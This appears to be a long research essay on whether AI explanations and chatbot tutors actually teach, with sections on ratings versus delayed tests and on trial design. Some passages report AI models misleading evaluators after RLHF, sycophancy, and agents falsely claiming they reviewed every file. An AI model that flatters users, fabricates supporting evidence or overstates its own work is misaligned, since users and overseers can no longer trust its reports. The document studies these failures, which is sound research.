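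The tutor's behaviour may provide further evidence. In *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) found that tutors' strategies were strong indicators of how students did, but that Llama 3 and GPT-4o struggled to predict what a tutor would do next.

These systems predict a student's next step or answer while help is usually still available, so they are usually forecasting assisted performance. A student can answer the next question correctly because of a hint in the previous one. None of the experiments described here tested whether a model could predict delayed retention, and the models they used were much less capable than current ones.

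Even a good estimate of what a learner knows is useful only if it changes the teaching. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. In 20 of them, the system explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and in 14 of those it used the estimate to choose what to do next. Only nine studies did both and also had an explicit teaching strategy and a measured outcome. The review also cites work from 2025 in which tutoring models changed their teaching little when given information about students' errors.

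One encouraging result comes from a five-month high school study of a tutor that combined a language model with adaptive practice. The tutor adjusted the difficulty of exercises to how students were doing, and its students did better on a final exam taken without help than students who had worked through a fixed sequence. The tutor's estimates of what each student knew were apparently good enough to choose better exercises, but the result does not show how accurate they were.

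## Testing explanations without relying on user ratings

Researchers know that this high school tutor helped because its students took an exam without using it. Many evaluations of AI explanations instead ask people to rate how well they understood what they read. Ratings are quick and cheap to collect, but they can replace a test only if they lead researchers to choose the same explanations.

### What self-assessments measure

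Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, pooled studies in which students and trainees rated their own knowledge. Armstrong and Fukami, in a commentary with the same main title, put the total at 166 studies and 41,237 learners, three-quarters of them university students. On average, the self-ratings correlated 0.59 with motivation and 0.34 with learning as measured by tests, so they accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in test scores. They were also more closely related to satisfaction than to learning.

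Self-ratings correlated more strongly with test scores when learners practised assessing themselves and received feedback on their accuracy, although the ratings still correlated more strongly with motivation. Self-ratings of current knowledge also matched test scores better than self-ratings of knowledge gained did, perhaps because people find it hard to remember how little they knew before. Despite the modest correlation between self-ratings and test scores, nearly a third of the evaluation studies that Sitzmann and colleagues examined had treated self-assessed knowledge as evidence of learning.

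Armstrong and Fukami go further and suggest that effective learning may come with lower self-ratings, because learning is often painful. The pooled correlation is positive, meaning that people who rate their knowledge higher tend to know more, so this is wrong as a general claim about learners. It could still be right about teaching methods, as it was in the Harvard physics classes, where students learned more from the method that felt worse.

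### Recent evaluations that stop at ratings

Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why a machine-learning system reached a decision, often with charts that non-specialists struggle to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven such charts, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the system's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

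Participants did not have to predict what a system would do or notice a mistake, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure people's mental models objectively. Some of the text could also have raised the ratings without improving understanding. In the explanation for a system that inspects circuit boards, participants read that its heat maps had helped inspectors catch 93 percent of defects instead of 82 percent. The chart for this system had the largest gain in rated understanding, 0.53 points, but it was also one of the harder charts to read, so an explanation had more room to help. In an earlier sample of 63 people, explanations by the much older GPT-4o had raised rated understanding by 0.43 points. The two gains do not differ reliably, so the ratings provide no evidence that the newer model explains charts better.

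Ratings do not always favour the AI. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions such as why leaves change colour, for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended level identified it for 50 percent of GPT-4's explanations, compared with 79 percent of explanations that the researchers had collected from websites. Other people rated how well explanations suited their own needs, and found GPT-4's about 20 percent less informative than those from websites. These ratings cannot show whether an explanation that looks right for high-school students actually teaches them.

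Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate how clear the steps were in models' written reasoning for medical calculations, and how confident they felt that they had understood them. Participants did not have to do a calculation themselves because many lacked the medical knowledge, which may also have left them unable to tell whether clear reasoning was correct.

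In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare explanations of why a system had labelled a product review as fake. The participants rated how well each type of explanation supported their decisions, but these ratings don't measure how many fake reviews they caught.

### Testing what people can do with an explanation

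*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) says explainable AI is based on the assumption that explanations help users form a mental model that closely matches what the system can do. Researchers can check this by asking people to predict the system's decisions.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of a model that estimated borrowers' risk of missing a loan payment. Participants spent up to ten minutes exploring a table of 16 loan requests, in which colours showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimated risk. They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. One group worked online alone, and the other worked with a researcher on a video call.

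| Average rating of own understanding (1–7) | Online, 107 people | Supervised, 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, while guessing would have produced 1.86. Both groups had learned something, but less than they thought. Writing an explanation reliably lowered ratings only in the supervised group, which also spent longer on every task. The online participants remained confident until they saw their results, when 67 percent lowered their rating.

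Chromik and colleagues gave the prediction questions only to people who had seen explanations. Their experiment shows that explanations raised felt understanding by 0.42 points online, but it does not show whether the explanations improved people's predictions.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two types of explanation in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. People saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In another, people made their own decision after seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them saw both types of explanation.

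| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred when making own decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who were making their own decisions preferred and trusted the list of ingredients, but it made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The prediction task would not have revealed this problem, since people predicted the AI's output equally well with both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had to study the explanations to predict the output, but when making a decision they could ignore the explanations and accept the AI's recommendation.

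Overall, the two explanations led to about the same share of correct decisions because the AI was usually right. The list of ingredients had a 3-point advantage when the AI was right, but this could be due to chance. If that advantage is real, the list would be the better choice for an AI that is right more than about 83 percent of the time. The best explanation can therefore depend on how often the system makes mistakes.

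Ratings also matched performance in one comparison. People who saw either type of explanation rated their understanding higher than people who saw only the recommendation, and they made more correct decisions (74 percent, compared with 68). But everyone made these decisions with the AI's help. An evaluation of a tutor or a chatbot's explanation also needs to test what people can do without the AI.

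### Why a positive correlation is not enough

Learners' ratings of their own understanding can be a fair guide to who knows more even when they don't reliably show which explanation taught more. Suppose three people learn about the Moon's phases from explanation A and three comparable people from explanation B. Each rates their understanding out of 10 and takes a test a week later.

| | Ratings | Test scores (%) | Average rating | Average score |
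|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 7, 8, 9 | 46, 50, 54 | 8 | 50 |
| Explanation B | 5, 6, 7 | 56, 60, 64 | 6 | 60 |

Within each group, test scores rise by four points for each extra rating point, so ratings and scores are perfectly correlated. But explanation A has the higher average rating, so choosing by average rating would lower the average test score by ten points. Learners who gave a rating of 7 scored 46 with explanation A and 64 with explanation B.

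Something other than learning, such as smoother prose or a friendlier tone, must raise ratings of A. It raises everyone's rating by a similar amount, so the order of learners within the group doesn't change. The average correlation of 0.34 that Sitzmann and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the better explanation getting the higher rating every time, half of the time or never.

To justify using ratings in place of tests, researchers need many randomised trials that measured both. For each trial, they can subtract the average rating of one explanation from that of the other, do the same with the test scores, and fit a line:

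difference in learning = a + b × (difference in rating) + error

Ratings are useful for choosing between explanations if b is clearly positive, a is close to zero and the errors are small enough that the line usually predicts which explanation taught more. Medical researchers apply a similar standard to surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure used in place of outcomes such as strokes. Surrogates can mislead. In the late 1980s, a large trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths.

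A handful of trials would not be enough. With ten trials and a correlation of 0.6 between the two differences, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 40 trials it runs from 0.35 to 0.77. Small trials can also create a misleading correlation, because a group that happens to contain stronger learners will tend to have both higher ratings and higher scores, even if the two explanations are equally good.

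Nobody has yet assembled such a set for AI explanations. The trials of lectures and chatbots described earlier had conflicting results, and they used different questions, from "I feel like I learned a great deal" to how helpful a chatbot was. A relationship between ratings and learning that held for one question and one kind of explanation would still need to be checked for others.

### When approval becomes a training target

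Ratings also affect how language models explain things, because developers use them to train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

Training a model on ratings is riskier than using them to compare two finished explanations. Training searches a huge range of possible answers for whatever raises approval, so it will find ways to raise it that have nothing to do with learning. Suppose ratings and learning had a correlation of 0.34 across a set of explanations. We would then expect an explanation rated two standard deviations above average to be only 0.68 standard deviations above average in learning. After enough training, even this estimate may no longer hold, because the model is producing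 explanations unlike those in the original set.

OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable results from trials with users.

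*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how training models on human feedback affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge either a computer program or an answer to a question about a long text. The training made the models more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned, for example, to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple checks but were hard to read.

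Later work suggests that the incentive remains. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Developers now test for sycophancy, and in mathematics and programming they can reward answers that a computer has checked. These measures make it harder for a convincing wrong answer to be rewarded, but they do not reward explanations that people remember.

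None of this work measured what people learned, but it shows that training on approval can make approval a less reliable sign of correctness and good advice. It is reasonable to expect the same for learning. Explanations may be especially vulnerable because approval depends partly on how easy an answer is to follow, and a model can make an answer easier to follow by removing the questions and pauses that would have made the user recall something. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted the same biased system almost ten times more when it came with misleading explanations than when it came with truthful ones.

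### A protocol for testing an explanation

A developer who wants to know which of two explanations of the Moon's phases teaches more could run the following trial.

1. Assign people at random to one of the explanations.
2. Give everyone a short baseline test before they see it.
3. Fix the study time, or let people stop when they like and record how long they took.
4. Ask for a rating and report it as a separate outcome.
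5. Take away the explanation and any AI, and test people straight away.
6. Test them again after at least a day, and preferably a week or more, with new questions.
7. Include transfer questions, such as how the Earth looks from the Moon.
8. Compare everyone assigned to one explanation with everyone assigned to the other.
9. Report how many people in each group missed each test.

A trial with a fixed study time shows how much people learn per minute, while one that lets people stop when they like shows what would happen in ordinary use, where an explanation that feels complete may lead them to stop early. In the second kind of trial, the main comparison should be unadjusted for study time, as Bergh and Vassar's was.

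Measuring how people use or learn from an explanation can change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues repeated their decision task with 11 people who thought aloud, eight preferred the examples of similar meals, the opposite of the result in the silent experiment. Thinking aloud probably made them study the explanations more closely. Rating their own learning or taking an immediate test can also change what people remember, perhaps more in one group than in the other. The developer can check for these effects by leaving out the rating for a random half of each group and the immediate test for another random half.

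Using new questions on the delayed test prevents people from scoring well just by remembering the first test. But if one set of questions is easier, the two scores aren't directly comparable. A simple solution is to write two sets and choose at random which one each person gets first. Whoever marks written answers should not know which explanation the person read.

People who skip the explanation or read only half of it stay in the analysis. Removing them would compare only the most patient readers of a long explanation with almost everyone who received a short one. People who miss the delayed test are a harder problem. Suppose 100 people receive each explanation, and 90 return in group A with an average score of 55, while 70 return in group B with an average of 60. If 90 people had returned in group B and the extra 20 had scored an average of 40, the group's average would have been (70 ×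 60 + 20 × 40)/90, or about 55.6. Nearly all of B's advantage could therefore come from differences in who returned. Reporting how many people returned from each group lets readers make this calculation, and paying people to come back reduces the problem.

### How many people to test

Let d be the true difference between two explanations in standard deviations of the test score. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

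n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. A baseline test reduces the number because it explains some of the variation between people. If it has a correlation of r with the final test, the required number shrinks by a factor of 1 − r².

| True difference (d) | People per group | With a baseline test (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
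| 0.50 | 63 | 47 |
| 0.27 | 215 | 161 |
| 0.18 | 485 | 363 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,178 |

The active medical classes achieved a difference of 0.27, and the average gain from AI was 0.18 in the experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed. Two explanations by similar chatbots will often differ by less. The number of people needed is proportional to 1/d², so halving the difference quadruples it. These sample sizes also assume that everyone takes the final test. If a fifth of the participants will probably drop out, a trial that needs 161 people per group should start with about 201.

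Many of the experiments described so far had about 40 or fewer people per group. A trial with 40 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. When such a trial finds no significant difference, the two explanations may still differ by an amount that matters.

Each person can also learn one topic from each type of explanation, as in several of the classroom studies. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 across people, this design needs about 108 people in total, instead of 430, to detect a difference of 0.27. The developer has to vary which topic comes with which explanation, and accept that the first session may affect the second.

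Ratings are tempting partly because they require few people. Detecting an effect as large as the one on rated understanding in the study by Truss and colleagues would take about 36 people in a single session, using the same kind of design. A company that serves millions of people can easily find 430, so its main difficulties are writing good questions and waiting a week.

### Cheaper substitutes and how to check them

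Developers may want to compare hundreds of versions of an explanation but cannot run a week-long trial for each. Several quicker measures could help them choose which versions to test on people.

Testing people immediately instead of after a delay still measures what they can do unaided, but it can lead a developer to choose the wrong method. Students who reread the passage about the Sun did better after five minutes and worse after a week. Before relying on immediate tests, a developer needs to run trials with both kinds of test to see whether differences between explanations on the immediate test predict differences on the delayed one.

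**Readability formulas** estimate the difficulty of a text from features such as word and sentence length. Joshi and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations for higher levels of education were longer and used more unusual words, but that estimated reading levels overlapped considerably across education levels. A formula can detect long sentences in an explanation for children, but not errors or missing steps.

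A developer can use a language model to judge which of two explanations would teach more. If the model was trained on human preferences, it could overrate the same fluent explanations that people do. It should therefore be checked against trials that measured learning, not against human ratings. Preferably, those trials were published after its training, so that it can't have memorised the results. The check also needs many trials to distinguish accuracy from luck. A model that chose the better explanation in 14 of 20 trials would look useful, but random guessing would do at least as well about 6 percent of the time.

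**Testing explanations with language models.** A language model can also read an explanation and then answer questions, which at least tests the explanation's content. Pal and colleagues used a version of this method on 100 medical calculations, giving one model's reasoning to other models after removing any statement of the final answer. The models' answers agreed 25 percent of the time without the shared reasoning and up to 66 percent of the time with it. The models also converged on wrong answers when the reasoning was wrong. People tended to give higher ratings to reasoning that produced more agreement, and their ratings were less closely related to accuracy, although they rated reasoning from only four sources. This method can therefore show whether an explanation leads to its conclusion, but someone still has to check that the conclusion is true.

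Using a model to stand in for a beginner is harder. It can probably already explain why the Moon has phases, so it may answer correctly after a poor explanation. It also does not get bored, skip a paragraph or forget the explanation over a week unless the developer simulates these things. A basic check is whether the simulated student, given no explanation, makes the same mistakes as real beginners. The simulated student should then reproduce the differences between explanations found in human trials, including trials in which people learned less from the explanation they preferred. Matching the average human score is not enough, because a simulation can do that and still rank the explanations incorrectly.

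All of these checks can become unreliable over time. If a developer trains a model to score well with a judge or a simulated student, the model may learn to exploit weaknesses in that substitute, just as models trained on approval exploited weaknesses in people's judgement. The safest use of a substitute is to narrow hundreds of versions down to two or three, test those on people, and use the results to recheck the substitute.

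### What ratings are still good for

Ratings directly measure how people feel about an explanation, which matters in its own right. They can show that people found it confusing, patronising or dull. Because ratings are linked with motivation, they may also help a developer guess whether people will come back for another lesson, though recording who comes back is better. Low ratings are a good reason to look for a problem, and comments can show where it is. When the tutors described earlier asked students whether they understood, "no" also seemed more informative than "yes".

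Better questions make self-assessments more informative. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found an average correlation of 0.47 between people's assessments of their language skills and their performance. The correlation depended on factors including whether people had criteria to judge by, what form the criteria took and whether people had received training. Asking people whether they could explain the Moon's phases to a friend gives them a criterion to judge by.

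If users rate an explanation by predicting their test score, researchers can also use the rating to measure bias and relative accuracy. If two explanations leave people with the same knowledge, the one that gives them a more accurate idea of what they know is better, because they can decide more sensibly what to study next.

People can also learn less from an explanation they dislike if they abandon it. In the example above, explanation A led to an average score of 50 and B to 60. Suppose that people who abandon B score 30, and that nobody abandons A. If more than a third of the people who start B abandon it, A produces the higher average score. A trial that analyses everyone assigned to each explanation will detect this, and ratings can help explain why it happened.

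## What an AI system can say about whether its explanation worked

A trial can show which of two explanations teaches people more on average, but during a conversation a chatbot's only evidence is what one user has typed. If the user asks "Do I understand this now?", a truthful answer depends on what the user has done so far.

No experiment appears to have compared ways for an AI system to report a learner's progress, so developers have to infer rules for such reports from research on memory, tutoring and testing. These rules are plausible, but nobody has shown that people learn more when a chatbot follows them.

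### Four claims in rising order of strength

The table lists claims a chatbot could make after explaining the Moon's phases, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "I gave you an explanation." | The text of the conversation | Whether the user read it |
| "You said it was clear." | The user's own words | Whether the user could explain it |
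| "You answered a new question without looking." | A correct answer to a question the explanation did not cover, given without the explanation or other help | How long the knowledge will last |
| "You answered again a week later." | Another correct unaided answer, and the dates of both | What the user will know after a longer gap |

A chatbot misleads its user when it has evidence for one of these claims but makes a stronger one. The most tempting example is to say "You understand it" when the user has only said the explanation was clear. Whether students said "yes" when a tutor asked if they understood was almost unrelated to their exam scores.

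Adak and colleagues similarly sort research on AI tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each study can support. Of the 88 studies they reviewed, 76 had at least evidence about the quality of the teaching, such as ratings of a tutor's replies. Ten measured what people learned, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention. These counts are not failure rates, because some studies, such as those of simulated students, may not claim that anyone learned anything. But even among the 34 studies that reported an outcome for the learner or the task, only one tested transfer or delayed retention.

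A chatbot should be careful about saying that a user answered "without looking", because it cannot tell whether the user scrolled up or opened another tab. If the app hides the explanation before asking the question, the chatbot can truthfully say "You answered with the explanation hidden". Otherwise it has to rely on the user to say whether they looked.

Someone also has to decide whether the user's answer was correct. For programming exercises, *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) argues that running and testing the student's code should settle this, and that the language model should only report the result. An explanation of the Moon's phases can't be tested that way. A reasonable substitute is to write the marking points before the user answers, then show the user which points their answer covered so that they can dispute the marking.

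Even a correct answer a week later doesn't establish that the explanation worked, because the user may have known the answer already. The chatbot can check for this by asking a question before the explanation. If the user got it wrong on Monday and answered a similar one correctly the next Monday, the chatbot can report the change. The user may still have learned the answer from a book in between, so only a trial with a comparison group could show that the explanation caused the improvement.

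### How much a "yes" should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much each kind of evidence should raise or lower the chance that a user will remember an explanation. Let p be the chance before any evidence, a the share of people who will remember and who give a certain response, and b the share of people who will not remember but give the same response. Then

chance after the response = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

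Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 200 users will still be able to explain the Moon's phases a week from now.

| Response straight after the explanation | Of the 100 who will remember | Of the 100 who will not | Chance of remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I understand" | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| "No, I don't understand" | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Correct unaided answer | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Wrong unaided answer | 20 | 70 | 22% |

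A "yes" raises the chance that a user will remember by only 3 points, because nearly everyone says it, including most who will forget. A correct answer raises the chance by 23 points. If the two responses were independent within each group of 100, a user who gave both would have a 75 percent chance of remembering, so the "yes" adds little to a correct answer.

Anthropic's *Map your understanding and build lessons from the gaps*, a guide to learning with the company's chatbot Claude, has a similar example about hiring. A good score for "culture fit" raises a candidate's chance of succeeding from 8 percent to only 11 percent, because almost every candidate scores well. A good score on a technical assessment raises it to 34 percent.

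A correct answer is weaker evidence when the question is multiple choice, because people can guess. Suppose the chatbot offered four possible answers, and everyone who would have failed the open question guessed at random. About 85 of those who will remember and 47 or 48 of those who won't would then choose correctly, so a correct answer would raise the chance of remembering to only 64 percent.

The difficulty of the topic also affects how likely a user is to remember an explanation. If only 20 percent of users remember a certain kind of explanation, a user who correctly answers an open question without help has a 40 percent chance of remembering it. Telling such users "You'll remember this" would be wrong more often than right. Even if the chance were 73 percent, it would be wrong for more than a quarter of them.

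A developer could replace the invented figures with real ones by recording how people respond to an explanation and testing them a week later. The chatbot could then say, for example, "About seven in ten people who answered this correctly could still explain it after a week." Without such data, it shouldn't offer a percentage, because GPT-4.1 greatly overestimated how often students would get the next step right.

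### Wording for a single chat

The following examples apply these rules to one conversation about the Moon.

| What has happened | Too strong | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has explained the phases | "Now you know why the Moon has phases." | "That's why the Moon has phases." |
| The user typed "that makes sense" | "Great, you've mastered this." | "Good. If you want to remember it, try explaining it tomorrow without looking back." |
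| The user answered a new question with the explanation on screen | "You clearly understand it." | "Correct, the Earth would look full. Would you like to try one with the explanation hidden?" |
| The user answered with the explanation hidden | "You won't forget this now." | "You worked that out with the explanation hidden. Another question next week would show whether you still can." |
| The user blamed the Earth's shadow | "You don't understand the phases." | "You're right that part of the Moon is dark. The Earth's shadow causes eclipses, though, and the phases have a different cause." |

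The supported versions are not much longer, and most contain no warning. They describe the Moon, the user's answer or something the user could do next. In the last row, the user can also learn what to correct from the supported version, but not from the general verdict.

### Wording for a tutor with memory

A tutor that remembers earlier conversations can make the strongest of the four claims, but it can also repeat an old mistake. Suppose the user types "that makes sense", and the tutor saves the note "User understands the phases of the Moon". A month later, the tutor reads the note, with nothing to show that it was based on one remark, and begins with "Since you already understand the phases, let's move on to tides."

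A better record contains events, dates and conditions:

- 3 March: said the explanation was clear.
- 10 March: explained the new and full Moon correctly with the explanation hidden, but not the half Moon.

People forget, so older evidence is a less reliable guide to what they know now. On 11 March, the tutor could say, "Yesterday you could explain the new and full Moon but not the half Moon. Shall we start there?" In June it should say, "You could explain the new and full Moon in March. Do you want to check whether you still can?"

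If the user has turned memory off, the tutor has no evidence about earlier sessions. It can accurately say "I have no record of what we covered", but not "You haven't learned this yet". The first test was also retrieval practice, so a correct answer on the second date is evidence about the explanation and the practice together.

### Models that overstate their own work

Telling a model to report accurately may not be enough. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how truthfully AI agents describe work they have just done. The researchers gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, sets of files to review, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. Every set was small enough for the models to process in full. The prompts did not pressure the agents to mislead, and asked them to report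 how they had scoped the review.

The researchers then compared each agent's final report with the record of its actions. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 percent. In 53 percent of these incomplete runs, they falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 28 percent they did not disclose the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59 to 96 percent across models. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

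Reviewing files is different from teaching, and the study contains no evidence about what models tell learners. But the result is still worrying for AI tutors, because these agents had the record of their own actions available and described those actions wrongly, and a tutor has much less evidence about what a learner remembers.

Ordinary software could reduce the risk by filling in the parts of a progress report that the system has logged, such as the date, the number of correct answers and whether the explanation was hidden. The model would then have fewer facts to get wrong. Developers could also use Smyth and colleagues' method to compare what a tutor tells learners about their progress with the log. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but Adak and colleagues recommend checking a tutor's estimate of what a learner knows against the learner's observed behaviour, rather than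 assuming the estimate is valid because the system produces one.

### How current study modes check understanding

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode in which their chatbot guides users with questions.

According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode can ask users what they already know, where they got stuck and what they would try next. It gives feedback on answers to open questions, can quiz users on request, and may use past chats if memory is on. One suggested prompt asks for a worked example and then a similar problem to try alone, which would produce useful evidence of whether the explanation worked. Another, "Pause after each step and ask if I understand", would mostly lead users to say yes.

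*How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* (Meares, 2025) describes using Google's Guided Learning mode to study Spanish and being tested after each explanation. Google has since added study notebooks. According to *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* (Kirtikar and Walport, 2026), these begin with a diagnostic quiz and adjust later lessons to the results of further quizzes. A notebook could therefore compare what a student knew before and after a lesson, if the later questions were new and as difficult as the earlier ones.

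In Anthropic's guide, Claude also asks a diagnostic question before it explains anything. In the guide's example, a user doesn't understand why a positive result on a 99 percent accurate test does not mean a 99 percent chance of being ill. Claude asks the user for the chance of illness in a specific case, and the wrong answer reveals the misconception. For someone who thinks they now understand, Anthropic suggests asking for five new scenarios, including some tricky ones, to test whether they do.

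None of these descriptions mentions hiding the explanation before a quiz or repeating a question after a set number of days. Users can do both themselves, but they would have to know it was worth doing.

The companies have also published little evidence about retention. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students. Those offered study mode scored about 15 percent higher in a microeconomics exam than those who used ordinary web resources without AI. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. OpenAI doesn't say how long after studying the students took the exams, and it reports no later test, although it says what really matters is whether the gains last. It is now studying nearly 20,000 students in Estonia over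 several months, and its measures include how well they remember material from earlier conversations.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons or to continue as usual. After eight weeks of lessons, the classes with Guided Learning scored 0.26 standard deviations higher. The lessons ended on 5 December 2025, and the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry gives 10 December as the end of data collection. Some of the questions may have covered lessons from weeks earlier, but the pupils had been studying mathematics throughout, so this end-of-course test cannot show what they remembered after the course.

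Anthropic's guide includes no learning results. Judging by their descriptions of these modes, none of the three companies has published a follow-up test given at a stated interval after people stopped using the modes. Independent researchers have run such tests for ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes, for example, tested students a week after they had used ChatGPT.

### Wording for a company's public claims

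Public claims about a product are usually about cause and effect, so they need a randomised comparison. Whoever makes them should also report who took part, what the product was compared with, how people used it and when they took the test.

Kirtikar and Walport write that Guided Learning is "proven to drive positive learning outcomes". Google had published the Sierra Leone results about two weeks earlier, and they do support a narrower statement:

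In 12 schools in Sierra Leone, classes that used Guided Learning in about half of their mathematics lessons scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an end-of-course test than classes taught as usual. Teachers planned and led the lessons. We have not yet reported whether the gain lasts.

The teachers set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion after pupils had worked with Gemini in pairs. Google and Fab AI say that these contributions were as essential as the AI. Using Guided Learning alone at home is very different from using it in these lessons.

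The choice of unit also affects how large a result sounds. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, describes the gain as "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". The technical report gives the same conversion but adds that the gain would move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Both descriptions can be right because the conversion implies that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically improve by only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The uncertainty is large in either unit. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, which is equivalent under the same conversion to anything from less than two months to more than three years of typical progress.

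Some claims describe what a feature is designed to do. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says its quizzes and feedback support retention, and Google (2025) says Guided Learning is suited to "understanding, retaining and mastering" a topic. Research on retrieval practice makes it plausible that quizzes help retention, but "We designed these quizzes to help you remember" would be clearer than wording that sounds like a result. OpenAI also quotes a student who, after three hours, understood a difficult concept "well enough to feel confident", which is evidence only of perceived learning.

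Companies sometimes word their claims carefully. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that access to ChatGPT improved the quality of students' work on an assignment. The wording limits the claim to performance with assistance. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* calls the evidence on AI and learning "early and mixed".

Outsiders may still distrust a company that measures its own success. OpenAI is developing a set of measures that includes automatic grading of conversations, and Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is openly cynical about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. The objection is strongest for this grading, since nobody yet knows how well the grades predict what people remember. It is weaker for the exam scores and established tests that OpenAI also plans to use, especially if outside researchers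 publish the results.

### Users who want an answer

A person who asks for the date of the next full Moon wants the right date and will probably never need to recall it. Retention is the wrong standard for judging that answer, and the chatbot has no reason to mention learning.

Such requests are common even in tools built for teaching. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI systems. The teachers had designed several of the tools for extended dialogue, but students mainly used them to get answers. When a tool was optional, students used it mostly around deadlines, and 59 percent of a semester's interactions fell in one exam week. When a tool was part of the course, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word.

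An AI system could find out what the user wants. Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces instructions for doing this in a calculus course. Claude should tutor students who want help understanding a concept or working through a problem, help directly with requests such as summaries, and ask briefly when the request is unclear. Asking only in unclear cases is sensible, because asking about goals before every answer would be a nuisance.

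The choice is harder when a student wants the answer tonight but needs the knowledge for an exam in May. Kobler and colleagues conclude that the setting affects students' behaviour more than their preferences do, although the courses they compared also differed in subject and software. In Sierra Leone, where teachers planned the lessons, an AI classifier labelled only 5 percent of pupils' conversations as focused on getting direct answers. Teachers may therefore be better placed than a chatbot to decide when students should work without answers. Administrators can already require study mode in some schools and universities that use ChatGPT. An adult using a chatbot at home should be free to decide when to work without answers.

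### Time, doubt and motivation

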